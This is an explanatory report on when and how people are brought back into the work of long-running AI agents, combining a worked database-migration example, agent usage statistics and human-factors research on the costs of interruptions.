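# When and how people are brought back into the work of long-running AI agents

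## What does it mean to bring a person back into an agent's work?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in repeated steps to pursue a goal a person has set. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a file search, an email account or a database. A language model without tools can only answer in text, whereas an agent can change things, sometimes for minutes or hours while the person who set the goal is busy elsewhere. At some points that person has to turn their attention back to the work to allow an action, supply a missing fact, check progress or take over. Since at least the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined when people should be brought back and what drawbacks this has, mostly with industrial plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles in mind.

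Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no generally agreed definition of an agent. The study counted any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. The definition above also requires repeated steps, because a system that used one tool once and then stopped would never leave a person out of the work long enough to matter.

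### The loop and the turn

The repeated steps follow a pattern that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, the harness, combines the person's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the text to a language model. The model produces either a message for the person or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text and sends everything to the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool request.

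Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* illustrates this cycle with a small job. A person asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one code file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests. It then reports that everything passes. The job takes three rounds of tool use and a closing message. Bigger jobs chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before it stops.

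A turn is the stretch of agent work between one human input and the next stop. In Bolin's usage, a turn can include any number of trips round the loop, and it ends when the agent returns control to the person with a message, which may be a question rather than a result. Anthropic's usage study likewise timed each turn from when the agent started until it finished, asked something or was interrupted by the user. The very longest turns lasted about 45 minutes in early 2026. Anthropic's developer guide, however, counts each trip round the loop as a turn, so the test-fixing job is four turns there and one turn here. Anyone who sets a maximum number of turns needs to know which sense applies, because with a limit of two in the guide's sense, the agent would have stopped before it edited anything.

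A re-engagement is any moment when a person's attention returns to work an agent has been doing alone. It need not coincide with the end of a turn. If an agent ends its turn with a question at 5:10 and nobody looks until 7:00, the re-engagement happens at 7:00. A person who checks on an agent that is still running and leaves without changing anything has also re-engaged, in the middle of a turn.

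### Six ways a person's attention returns

Suppose the owner of a small company asks an agent at 5 p.m. to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, then starts writing a proposal that a client expects in the morning. The agent can read and write to both databases and send email from the company's account. The job would take four hours without any stops.

At 5:10 the agent finds 600 customers who each appear twice, with different addresses. The agent can't tell from the owner's request which address to keep, so it asks. This is a clarifying question, a request for information or a choice that the instructions did not settle. The owner may already know the answer or have to find out.

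At 5:20 the agent stops again, this time because the owner told it at the start to wait after the first 500 records. This is a scheduled check, a planned point at which a person confirms that the work so far is right. It happens whether or not anything is wrong.

At 6:40 the owner gets an alert on their phone. A separate monitoring program has found that the number of records leaving the old database no longer matches the number arriving in the new one. A monitor like this can catch a fault that the agent has missed, but the agent keeps copying unless the monitor can also stop it.

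At 7:30, between two sections of the proposal, the owner opens the agent's log, sees that it is copying a table of test accounts nobody needs, and tells it to skip them. Nothing alerted the owner, who decided to step in unprompted. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) models this kind of behaviour as a set of loops. While the agent runs, the user keeps choosing whether to leave it alone or watch, so even full delegation is a repeated choice. A user who is watching may see something and intervene; otherwise, they keep watching or go back to other work.

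At 8:45 the agent has copied everything, and the next step is to delete the old database. Deletion is an irreversible action, meaning one that nobody can undo, or only with great difficulty. So the agent sends an approval prompt, which asks the owner to allow or refuse one specific action before the agent takes it. In Anthropic's software for developers, rules attached to the tools determine when this happens: some tools can run without approval, some need it, and some never run. If the owner refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of the tool call and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An owner who refuses the deletion might therefore get a second prompt a minute later, for moving the old database to an archive.

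The last kind of return, the review of finished work, begins at 9, when the agent reports that the migration is complete. According to *Atlas* (2026), researchers coming back to a long autonomous run have to determine which decisions mattered, how they shaped the output and whether the run advanced the goal. The 600 duplicates deserve more of the owner's attention than the other records do. So does any similar choice the agent made without asking, but those choices are harder to find because the agent may well leave them out of a closing message of a few lines.

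People who write about agents often classify a whole deployment by the role of the person in it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes three such roles. A person "in the loop" approves every consequential action before it runs, a person "on the loop" watches alerts or a dashboard and intervenes on exceptions, and a person "out of the loop" lets the agent act alone with occasional guidance. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five roles. An operator directs every action, a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, a consultant supplies expertise and preferences, an approver gives the go-ahead in risky or failed states, and an observer can only monitor and press an emergency off switch. The owner in the example was a consultant at 5:10 and an approver at 8:45. Labels like these help an organisation decide how much governance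 a system needs, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels for this purpose. They are too coarse to determine when the agent should contact the owner during a job.

### Four costs

Every one of these returns costs something, and so does leaving one out.

The most visible burden is the interruption to the person's other work. When the question about duplicates arrives, the owner spends a minute answering it, then more time getting back into the half-written paragraph. The person also faces context recovery, the effort of reconstructing the goal, what has changed and a sensible next step after time away. At 8:45 the owner can press "allow" in a second, but an informed answer requires knowing whether all the records have arrived, whether the mismatch from 6:40 turned out to be harmless, and whether a backup exists. Someone who approves without finding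 out avoids that effort but accepts more of the risk.

Until someone answers a question or a prompt, at least the part of the job that depends on the answer has to wait. If the owner reads the 5:10 question at 6:30, the migration may finish 80 minutes late. Finally, an error nobody catches can cause harm or rework. If the agent reads day-first dates as month-first, every record it copies after that adds to the repair. If it then emails renewal notices based on those dates, the repair includes apologising to customers.

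Reducing one of these problems tends to make another worse. An agent that proceeds on a provisional guess about the duplicates doesn't have to wait, but the guess may be wrong. Saving questions for one long session interrupts work on the proposal less often, but leaves the owner with more to catch up on.

Asking before every action and reporting only at the end both take more time than a few returns at chosen points, as some made-up figures show. Suppose the migration has 200 actions, each return takes two minutes of the owner's time and keeps the agent idle for three more, and there is a one-in-three chance that the agent misreads something near the start and spoils all the work that follows. If the agent asks before every action, the returns alone take 1,000 minutes, more than sixteen hours, even if the owner always catches the misreading. If it reports only at the end, there is one five-minute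 return and a one-in-three chance of redoing four hours of work, for an average total of about 85 minutes. Three returns (the check at 5:20, the approval prompt before the deletion and the final review) take 15 minutes. A misreading caught at 5:20 spoils only twenty minutes of work, which adds about 7 minutes on average, for a total of about 22 minutes.

This result depends on counting a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the owner's. If nobody minds when the migration finishes and every step is reversible, redoing it overnight does little harm, and a single review at the end may be the best plan. Irreversible actions rule that out. An agent that deletes the old database at 8:45 without asking, and gets its first review at 9, may have destroyed the only correct copy of the dates. When the owner is brought back therefore matters as much as how often, and *Stop Hand-Holding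 Your Coding Agent* puts the human checkpoint on the irreversible step rather than the routine one. Anthropic similarly argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in fewer stops, but the arithmetic above gives some independent support to its claim about friction.

### Where the question comes from

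Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles for undersea work. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach, so they considered ways for a person to hand tasks to a machine and then monitor it, and they described the options as ten levels of automation. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint the condensed version that most people know. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5, which corresponds to the approval prompt in today's AI agents, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts and then has to inform the person. At level 10 it ignores the person. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan presents the scale as a reply to the popular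 notion that a system is either automated or not, and denies that it was ever guidance for designers.

Designers still took it as guidance. Johnson and colleagues object that the original table described "a single elemental decisive step", and later researchers stretched it to cover whole activities. The migration supports their objection, since the right level for copying a record is wrong for deleting a database. They also note that one of the original levels has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which assumes the human is paying attention at that moment.

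*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial process plants, examines whether anyone can pay attention in that way. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can. They leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Automation then erodes the abilities operators need for this work. Manual skill fades without practice, and so does the operator's running picture of the plant, which consists more of predictions and decisions already made than of raw readings. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture, whereas an operator who must take over in a hurry acts on minimal information. Monitoring is also difficult because people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. The plant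 therefore has to rely on alarms, and it is unclear who would notice a broken one. Since the computer considers more factors, and does so faster, than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

Most of this applies to the owner of the database being migrated, except that an agent copying records can usually halt at 6:40 and lose only time. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap. The hard cases are those, like an aircraft in the air, that someone has to keep stable. If the agent is halfway through switching the company's live website to the new database, halting may itself do damage, and the owner is in the same position as Bainbridge's operator.

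A separate line of research began with office software. In the 1990s, designers disagreed about whether to build programs that act on the user's behalf or better tools for users to handle directly. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz proposed combining the two, using a meeting scheduler as his example, and gave a rule for when such a program should act and when it should ask. His 1999 paper *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* makes the same case for mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the machine can start the next exchange. An agent starts one by asking a clarifying question, and its owner starts one by deciding to step in. But the user of a meeting scheduler is sitting in front of it. According to *Atlas*, current tools such as Magentic-UI, which lets people steer a web agent and guard its actions as it works, are also designed for a person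 who stays present, whereas someone who returns after a long run has to reconstruct decisions the agent made hours earlier.

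## How often do people step in now, and why?

The evidence on how often people step in comes from software logs, mostly from coding agents. These logs record when an agent started and stopped, and when a person typed something or halted it. They show fairly well how long agents work between human inputs, but not whether anyone was watching in the meantime.

### How long agents work before they stop

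For its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed every turn in interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. The rise was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, there should have been a jump with each release, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

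Independent data show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions between January and September 2026 from public repositories whose developers had agreed to logging. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The volunteers are early adopters, though, and about 16% of all sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

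Turns are this short partly because someone using Claude Code interactively is usually at the keyboard. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in the background. A developer assigns it a written issue, and it returns a pull request, a proposed code change that someone then merges or closes. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 of these pull requests from August to November 2025. Copilot's median first run lasted 14.9 minutes, about twenty times as long as the typical Claude Code turn. In 58% of cases, the developer never sent Copilot back to do more. When developers did, the median was two rounds.

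The share of work that needed nobody was smaller than that 58%. Developers closed more than a third of those pull requests without merging them, and they added their own code to 38% of the ones they merged. Only about 22% of all the pull requests were merged with neither a further instruction nor a developer's own code.

A long run doesn't always mean a hard task, either. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for his phone app. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest included time spent running tests, building the app and waiting for the next message. After a few changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features. So although run time is the right measure of how long a person has been away, it is a poor measure of how much happened in that time.

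The same problem affects one of Anthropic's comparisons. METR, a research nonprofit, had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic compared this with the 99.9th percentile of running time in its own data, about 42 minutes, and concluded that people give agents less latitude than the models can handle. The company concedes that human working time and machine running time are not directly comparable. If a model did five hours of human work in 42 minutes, the two figures would differ this much even if people gave it all the latitude it could handle.

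Counting actions avoids the problem of slow tests. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average. *TraceLab* (2026), which traces both Claude Code and Codex, reports a similar figure of 11 tool calls per request. In Anthropic's data, prompts from people whom its classifier rated as novices at the task set off about five actions each, compared with 12 for experts.

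Even a count of prompts can overstate human input, because a harness may send the model reminders and scheduled wake-up messages labeled "user". According to *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote 75% of the "user" messages in a sample of Claude Code sessions but only 31% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Counting every "user" message in OpenClaw as human would therefore give more than three times the true number of human inputs.

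### Why auto-approval and interruptions rise together

Anthropic also compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without approval prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

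Approval prompts and interruptions are partly substitutes, which explains the apparent contradiction. Suppose someone objects to what the agent is doing in nine of every 100 turns. With approval prompts on, they might refuse an action in four of those turns and interrupt in the other five. With prompts off, they have to interrupt in all nine. If the logs count refusals separately, the interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% even though the person objects just as often.

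Anthropic thinks the combination is a sign of active monitoring, where experienced people let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The example shows that the same figures could arise without people paying any more attention. Longer turns would have a similar effect because they leave more time to interrupt. Anthropic itself mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

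The experienced users were also heavy users, who may have interrupted the agent often from the start. Only about five months passed between the September sign-up date and the study's publication, so reaching 750 sessions took about five sessions a day. The two trends are also separate averages, so the extra interruptions could come mostly from sessions in which people still approve every action. Comparing auto-approved with manually approved sessions among equally experienced people would be a much better test.

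Baumann and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from Claude Code sessions, where users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After roughly 46% of prompts, users pushed back once the agent had finished, by correcting its work, rejecting it or reporting that something was broken. Pushback was about as common when the agent had written more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, so people who hand over nearly all the writing still look at the results. But this pushback came after the turn had ended, and it doesn't show that anyone was watching during the turn.

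In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends its planning phase, although such calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. At that point the agent has finished a plan but has not yet changed any code, so many of these interruptions look more like responses to a proposal than the result of watching the agent work.

I think the most that follows is that some experienced users do watch.

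The figures cannot show how many of the other 91% of turns were being watched by anyone. Most turns also last under a minute, so a rate per turn mostly describes work that the person has hardly had time to leave.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall can be consistent with experienced users' higher interruption rate, because an "intervention" here probably means any message from a person. If it meant only interruptions, a session would need about 37 turns to contain 3.3 of them at the experienced users' rate of 9% of turns. Better models could explain much of the fall, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, even if people watch just as closely.

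### Reasons for stopping

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons behind them. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
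| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of Claude's stops were requests for something it lacked, and only 11% were requests for permission. Claude chose to make these stops, which appear to be separate from the approval prompts that the harness raises automatically. Better preparation could prevent some of the stops. If the owner of the customer database gives the agent the right passwords at 5 p.m., it won't have to stop and ask for them at 6, but it will have access it doesn't need during that hour.

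The largest group of human interruptions fits the idea of a person catching a problem, but many of the others don't. For example, some people stop the agent because they already have what they need. The listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions. People seldom explain why they interrupted, so Claude had to infer the reasons from the surrounding session, and privacy restrictions kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the transcripts by hand.

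Sohail and colleagues read a small sample by hand. Across 12 pull requests with interventions, developers most often suggested a different design or supplied requirements missing from the original issue. This broadly agrees with Anthropic's leading reason. But clearer instructions do not always help. One developer assigned the same issue to Copilot three times and rewrote its title to make the expected naming clear. Copilot made the same naming mistake on the third attempt, and the developer had to repeat the correction before merging the work.

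The sources disagree about whether Claude Code or its users stop the work more often. Anthropic, using 500,000 sessions, found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted more often than Claude Code asked, which it did in only about 3% of turns. Part of the gap may come from what counts as asking. Baumann and colleagues give a call to Claude Code's dedicated question tool as an example, and a count based on that tool would miss questions written in an ordinary closing message. The two groups of users also differ, so neither figure is a safe estimate for other agents.

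The 46% figure for pushback needs similar caution because a language model labelled the prompts. On a test set of 100, the model agreed with human annotators 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback. The interruption rate is more reliable because the logs record interruptions directly.

### Larger tasks and several agents at once

OpenAI's data on Codex describe what people hand over rather than how often they step in. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a model's estimates of how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated to take more than eight hours, the share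 rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises readers to treat these thresholds as directional rather than exact. The measure also rises when people use Codex more, so the figures don't show that the typical request has become much larger. If one request in 100 is an eight-hour task, someone who makes ten requests in a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one such request, and someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance.

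People tend to give an agent the largest piece of work first. The opening request in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Similarly, Sohail and colleagues found that the Copilot run after a developer's first intervention was 8.4 minutes shorter than the one before it, while later interventions did not significantly change run length. This evidence suggests that people are usually away longest at the start of a job, before they have seen any of the agent's work on it.

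More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as simultaneous if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds in different threads. In the week before 11 June 2026, about 64% of individual users and 67% of users in outside organisations ran only one agent at a time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. Among the staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. The median employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock.

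The authors, who all work for OpenAI or are paid by it, present its staff's use of agents as an example of what agent use may become. They also say these workers are unrepresentative, because OpenAI doesn't limit their usage, trains them and encourages them to share methods. A firm that pays for every run and has to protect its clients' files may never work this way.

Even enthusiastic staff may not hand over much work outright. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. The models have improved a great deal since. *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model*, a Romanian news report published by Mediafax in September 2026, gives a newer company figure of 26% for the share of Anthropic's research and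 development that Claude led, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. The two figures do not form a trend, because the survey asked people what they could hand over and the newer figure describes how the company classes its work.

### Agents outside coding

Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers built gives the widest view of other work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. These figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. But a person may review the work later,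 in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic cannot see.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, which is more reassuring about the average action than about a whole job. In the database migration, only one of the 200 actions (0.5%) is a deletion that nobody could undo. Coders can also run a program to see whether it works, which makes it easier to let an agent proceed and correct it afterwards. Anthropic expects people to move away from step-by-step approval more slowly, or in a different way, where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it, as it often does in law or medicine.

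## What does an interruption cost the person who is interrupted?

Evidence on how interruptions affect people comes mostly from offices and laboratories, and nearly all of it is older than today's agents. Agent logs don't record what people stopped doing to answer an agent, or how stopping affected them.

Researchers have measured at least four effects of an interruption on the person interrupted. Suppose the owner of the customer database is halfway through a paragraph of the proposal at 5:10 when the agent asks which address to keep. The first measure is the time until the owner returns to the proposal, including the minute spent answering and anything else done on the way, such as reading two new emails. The second is the resumption lag, the time between returning to a suspended task and making the first useful move in it. The owner may, for example, reread a page before writing the next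 word. The third is mistakes made afterwards, such as leaving out a price. The fourth is how the owner feels, since they may be more rushed and irritated even if the proposal turns out just as well.

These measures can differ widely for the same interruption. Someone who answers the agent and then spends twenty minutes on invoices is away from their original task for a long time, but may need only seconds to resume it. Another person may return to their writing right after answering, but stare at the paragraph for five minutes before resuming.

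### Where 23 minutes and 15 seconds comes from

The best-known figure about interruptions is that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to regain their focus. Many websites repeat it, but NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) traced it to a 2008 laboratory paper that does not contain the figure.

Gloria Mark, an informatics researcher at the University of California, Irvine, used fieldwork to study how office workers return to interrupted work. Observers followed 36 workers for about three days each and timed every activity to the second, according to the slides for her talk *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008). The researchers then grouped the activities into projects, each with its own goal, people and deadlines. The workers resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they worked on an average of 1.92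 other projects.

The 23 minutes run from when a person leaves a project to when they come back to it, so they include the interruption and the work on other projects, but not the refocusing that would follow. Mark explains the figure in much the same way in a Gallup interview, *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, where she treats the effort of getting reoriented as separate from the 23 minutes. Her informants told her that this effort was high. UC Irvine's *Quartz* (2016), a short notice about a news article that quoted her, still described the figure as the time people take to return to their work.

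*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) gives more detail for 24 people at a company that provided technology and accounting services. They resumed 77.2% of interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds and 2.26 other projects. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average. Since nobody can be away for less than zero minutes, some very long absences must have pulled the average up, and people typically returned much sooner, probably. The samples of 24 and 36 may overlap, so the similar averages are not independent confirmation.

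About half of the interruptions were people's own decisions to stop, and some were lunch or personal breaks. People came back somewhat sooner after an outside interruption (about 23 minutes) than after one of their own (29 minutes), although this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They spent only about 11 minutes on a project before something interrupted them or they moved on, so part of the absence after any one interruption would have happened anyway.

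### How one alert becomes a long absence

For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Horvitz used logging software to record on-screen activity that an observer taking notes would often miss. They ran it on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks and collected 2,267 hours of activity. The software recorded email and instant-message alerts, and which windows people had open and were using. If someone switched to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, the researchers counted the switch as a response to it.

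People responded that quickly to 41% of email alerts and 71% of message alerts. After switching to email, whether quickly or not, they took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left, and after switching to messages they took eight. In that time they did much more than deal with the alert. For example, they opened emails at about seven times their normal rate, then moved on to other programs. Iqbal and Horvitz call this a chain of diversion.

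People did not start working again as soon as they returned to a program. After a quick response to an alert, they took another 16.5 minutes on average for email, and 11 minutes for messages, to become active again in the original task. Iqbal and Horvitz call this period resumption, but it includes time spent cycling through several open programs, so it is not a pure resumption lag. For email, the two periods total about 26 minutes, which is close to Mark's field averages, although the studies did not measure between quite the same events.

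After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to resume work in the window they had been using just before. The log doesn't show whether they forgot the task or sensibly changed priorities. The study had no comparison period without alerts, and everyone interviewed said they habitually checked email unprompted, so not all of this time can be attributed to the alerts. People took longer to return to windows that were mostly covered by other windows, and several said that seeing the unfinished work reminded them to return to it.

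### When interrupted people finish sooner

*The Cost of Interrupted Work*, a 2008 laboratory study by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, is often cited for the 23 minutes, but its result is a different one. The researchers asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager just back from holiday. Each person used a simple fact sheet to answer three batches of 12 emails, one without interruptions and two in which a "supervisor" broke in about every two minutes by phone or instant message. In one interrupted batch the supervisor asked about personnel matters, as the emails did, and in the other about unrelated things, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The researchers varied the order of the batches and subtracted the time spent on the supervisor's questions from the time each batch took.

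| Average result | No interruptions | Same topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure (1–20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the interrupted batches about 10% sooner, with no significant difference in errors or politeness, but they reported more of every kind of strain. Mark and her co-authors suggest that people who expect to lose time work faster and write less to compensate. When the questions matched the topic of the emails, people spent 11% less time and wrote 7% fewer words, so shorter emails may account for part of the saving. Whether the topics matched made no significant difference to speed, although people in the field study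 described interruptions about their current project as helpful.

We can't conclude much about harder work from these results. Writing a 30-word reply from a fact sheet requires keeping little in mind, and each email is a new task. The researchers counted errors such as spelling and typing mistakes, so they would have missed a weak argument in a proposal. They also measured only the total time, and they point out that people may well have been slow just after each interruption and made up for it later. Each batch took only about 20 minutes, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people would get used to the strain or whether it would build up over a whole day.

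An experiment with a jigsaw puzzle found the opposite. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (Conard and Marsh, 2010) compared 110 undergraduates and found that those who worked undisturbed were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. Stress was higher with several interruptions than with none, but it was low in both groups, and people felt no more time pressure. This fits the explanation from the email experiment quite well, because people can write a shorter email but can't leave pieces out of a puzzle, and they have less reason to hurry if they don't feel pressed for time.

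Some outcomes may also be too coarse to show that an interruption made people forget something. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no overall reduction in the quality of people's choices, apparently because they continued with the earlier information they still remembered. People can still choose the best option if what they remember is enough to identify it.

### Errors after a few seconds

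Very short interruptions can do damage that hardly shows in how long the work takes. For *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick taught 300 students a task with seven steps in a fixed order, using the word UNRAVEL as a memory aid. Each step was a small choice about letters and digits on a screen, such as judging whether a character was underlined or in italics for the U step. After L, the students started again at U. About every six steps, a box appeared, and they had to type a few characters into it before continuing from where they had left off.

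Interruptions that required typing four characters lasted 4.4 seconds on average. On the next step, students chose the wrong place in the sequence 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Interruptions that required typing two characters lasted 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, and students chose the wrong place 4.3% of the time on the next step, compared with 2.0% on later steps. That is about one extra error for every 25 longer interruptions and one for every 43 shorter ones. The effect disappeared after the first step. When students picked the right step, they were no more likely than usual to give the wrong answer, so the extra errors came from losing their place in the sequence. They slowed down by only about a third of a second after the longer interruptions and not measurably after the shorter ones.

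Earlier experiments had usually found the reverse, with people slower after an interruption but no less accurate. Altmann and colleagues think the results differ because of what people could see. Many of the earlier tasks had richer displays, so people could take time to work out where they had been. The UNRAVEL screen didn't show which step came next, so extra time would not have helped much. People who lose their place take longer if the screen lets them find it again, and make more errors if it doesn't. A study that measures only time or only errors can therefore easily miss the effect of an interruption.

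### Interrupted programmers

Programming is closer to the work of many people who use agents, but the evidence about it is weaker. Ma, Huang and Leach, in *Breaking the Flow* (2024), had 20 computer science students write, interpret and review code while messages popped up on the screen and people walked in with questions. The students didn't know the interruptions were part of the experiment.

When students were interpreting short pieces of code, a pop-up of at most 100 words that seemed to come from the lead researcher added about 164 seconds per problem, including the time spent on the pop-up. The paper reports the same increase for a second message of this kind, but that number doesn't fit the standard error and p-value given with it, so one of the three is probably a misprint. Pop-ups from less important senders had no significant effect. Visitors didn't either, but the researchers left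 the visits themselves out of the timing. On the easiest problem, interrupted students took 230 seconds longer, more than twice the usual time. On the hardest, they took 24 seconds longer, which could easily be chance.

The results for reviewing code are hard to believe. Students who saw an advertisement finished about 30 minutes sooner if someone also walked in on them. With 20 students spread across so many combinations of interruptions, a few unusually slow or fast people could produce that difference.

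The measures of strain also conflict. Students rated visits as more stressful than pop-ups, by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, but their heart rhythms varied more after visits, which usually indicates less stress. Ma and colleagues compared only the 30 seconds before and after each interruption, and talking to a visitor changes a person's breathing and movement, so the wristband may have measured the effects of talking rather than lower stress. The ratings may also be misleading, because students gave them afterwards and may have judged how awkward it was to have a professor walk in.

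Larger samples suggest that programmers rarely return to interrupted work quickly. According to *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017), Parnin and Rugaber studied 86 programmers and found that they resumed only a small percentage of interrupted programming tasks in less than a minute. More precise figures need checking against their sources. For instance, ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says* credits Ma and colleagues with finding that developers need 10 to 15 minutes to resume editing code and 30 to 45 minutes to recover the full context, but their paper contains neither figure.

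### The cost of one question from an agent

None of these researchers timed interruptions by an AI agent, so estimating how long the 5:10 question would keep the owner from the proposal requires several inferences. The first is that people respond to an agent's notification as people at Microsoft responded to email and message alerts in 2007. The two arrive in much the same way, though a question about the owner's own database may feel more urgent than most email. If the comparison holds, the owner will be away from the proposal for about 20 to 25 minutes on average, and occasionally for the rest of the evening.

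The owner spends most of that time on other things, many of them useful, so multiplying 23 minutes by ten questions to get nearly four hours would overstate the time lost. The direct loss is the minute spent answering plus the resumption lag. The evidence on the lag ranges from no net loss of time on easy emails to two or three minutes on short pieces of code, including the time spent on the pop-up. Extending that range to a proposal is a guess, but a total of two to five minutes per question seems reasonable.

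The choice between a few returns and a single review at the end does not depend much on exactly how long each return takes. The earlier made-up figures for the migration assumed that each return took two minutes of the owner's time and kept the agent idle for three. With everything else unchanged, three returns are still better than one final review until each return takes about 37 minutes in total.

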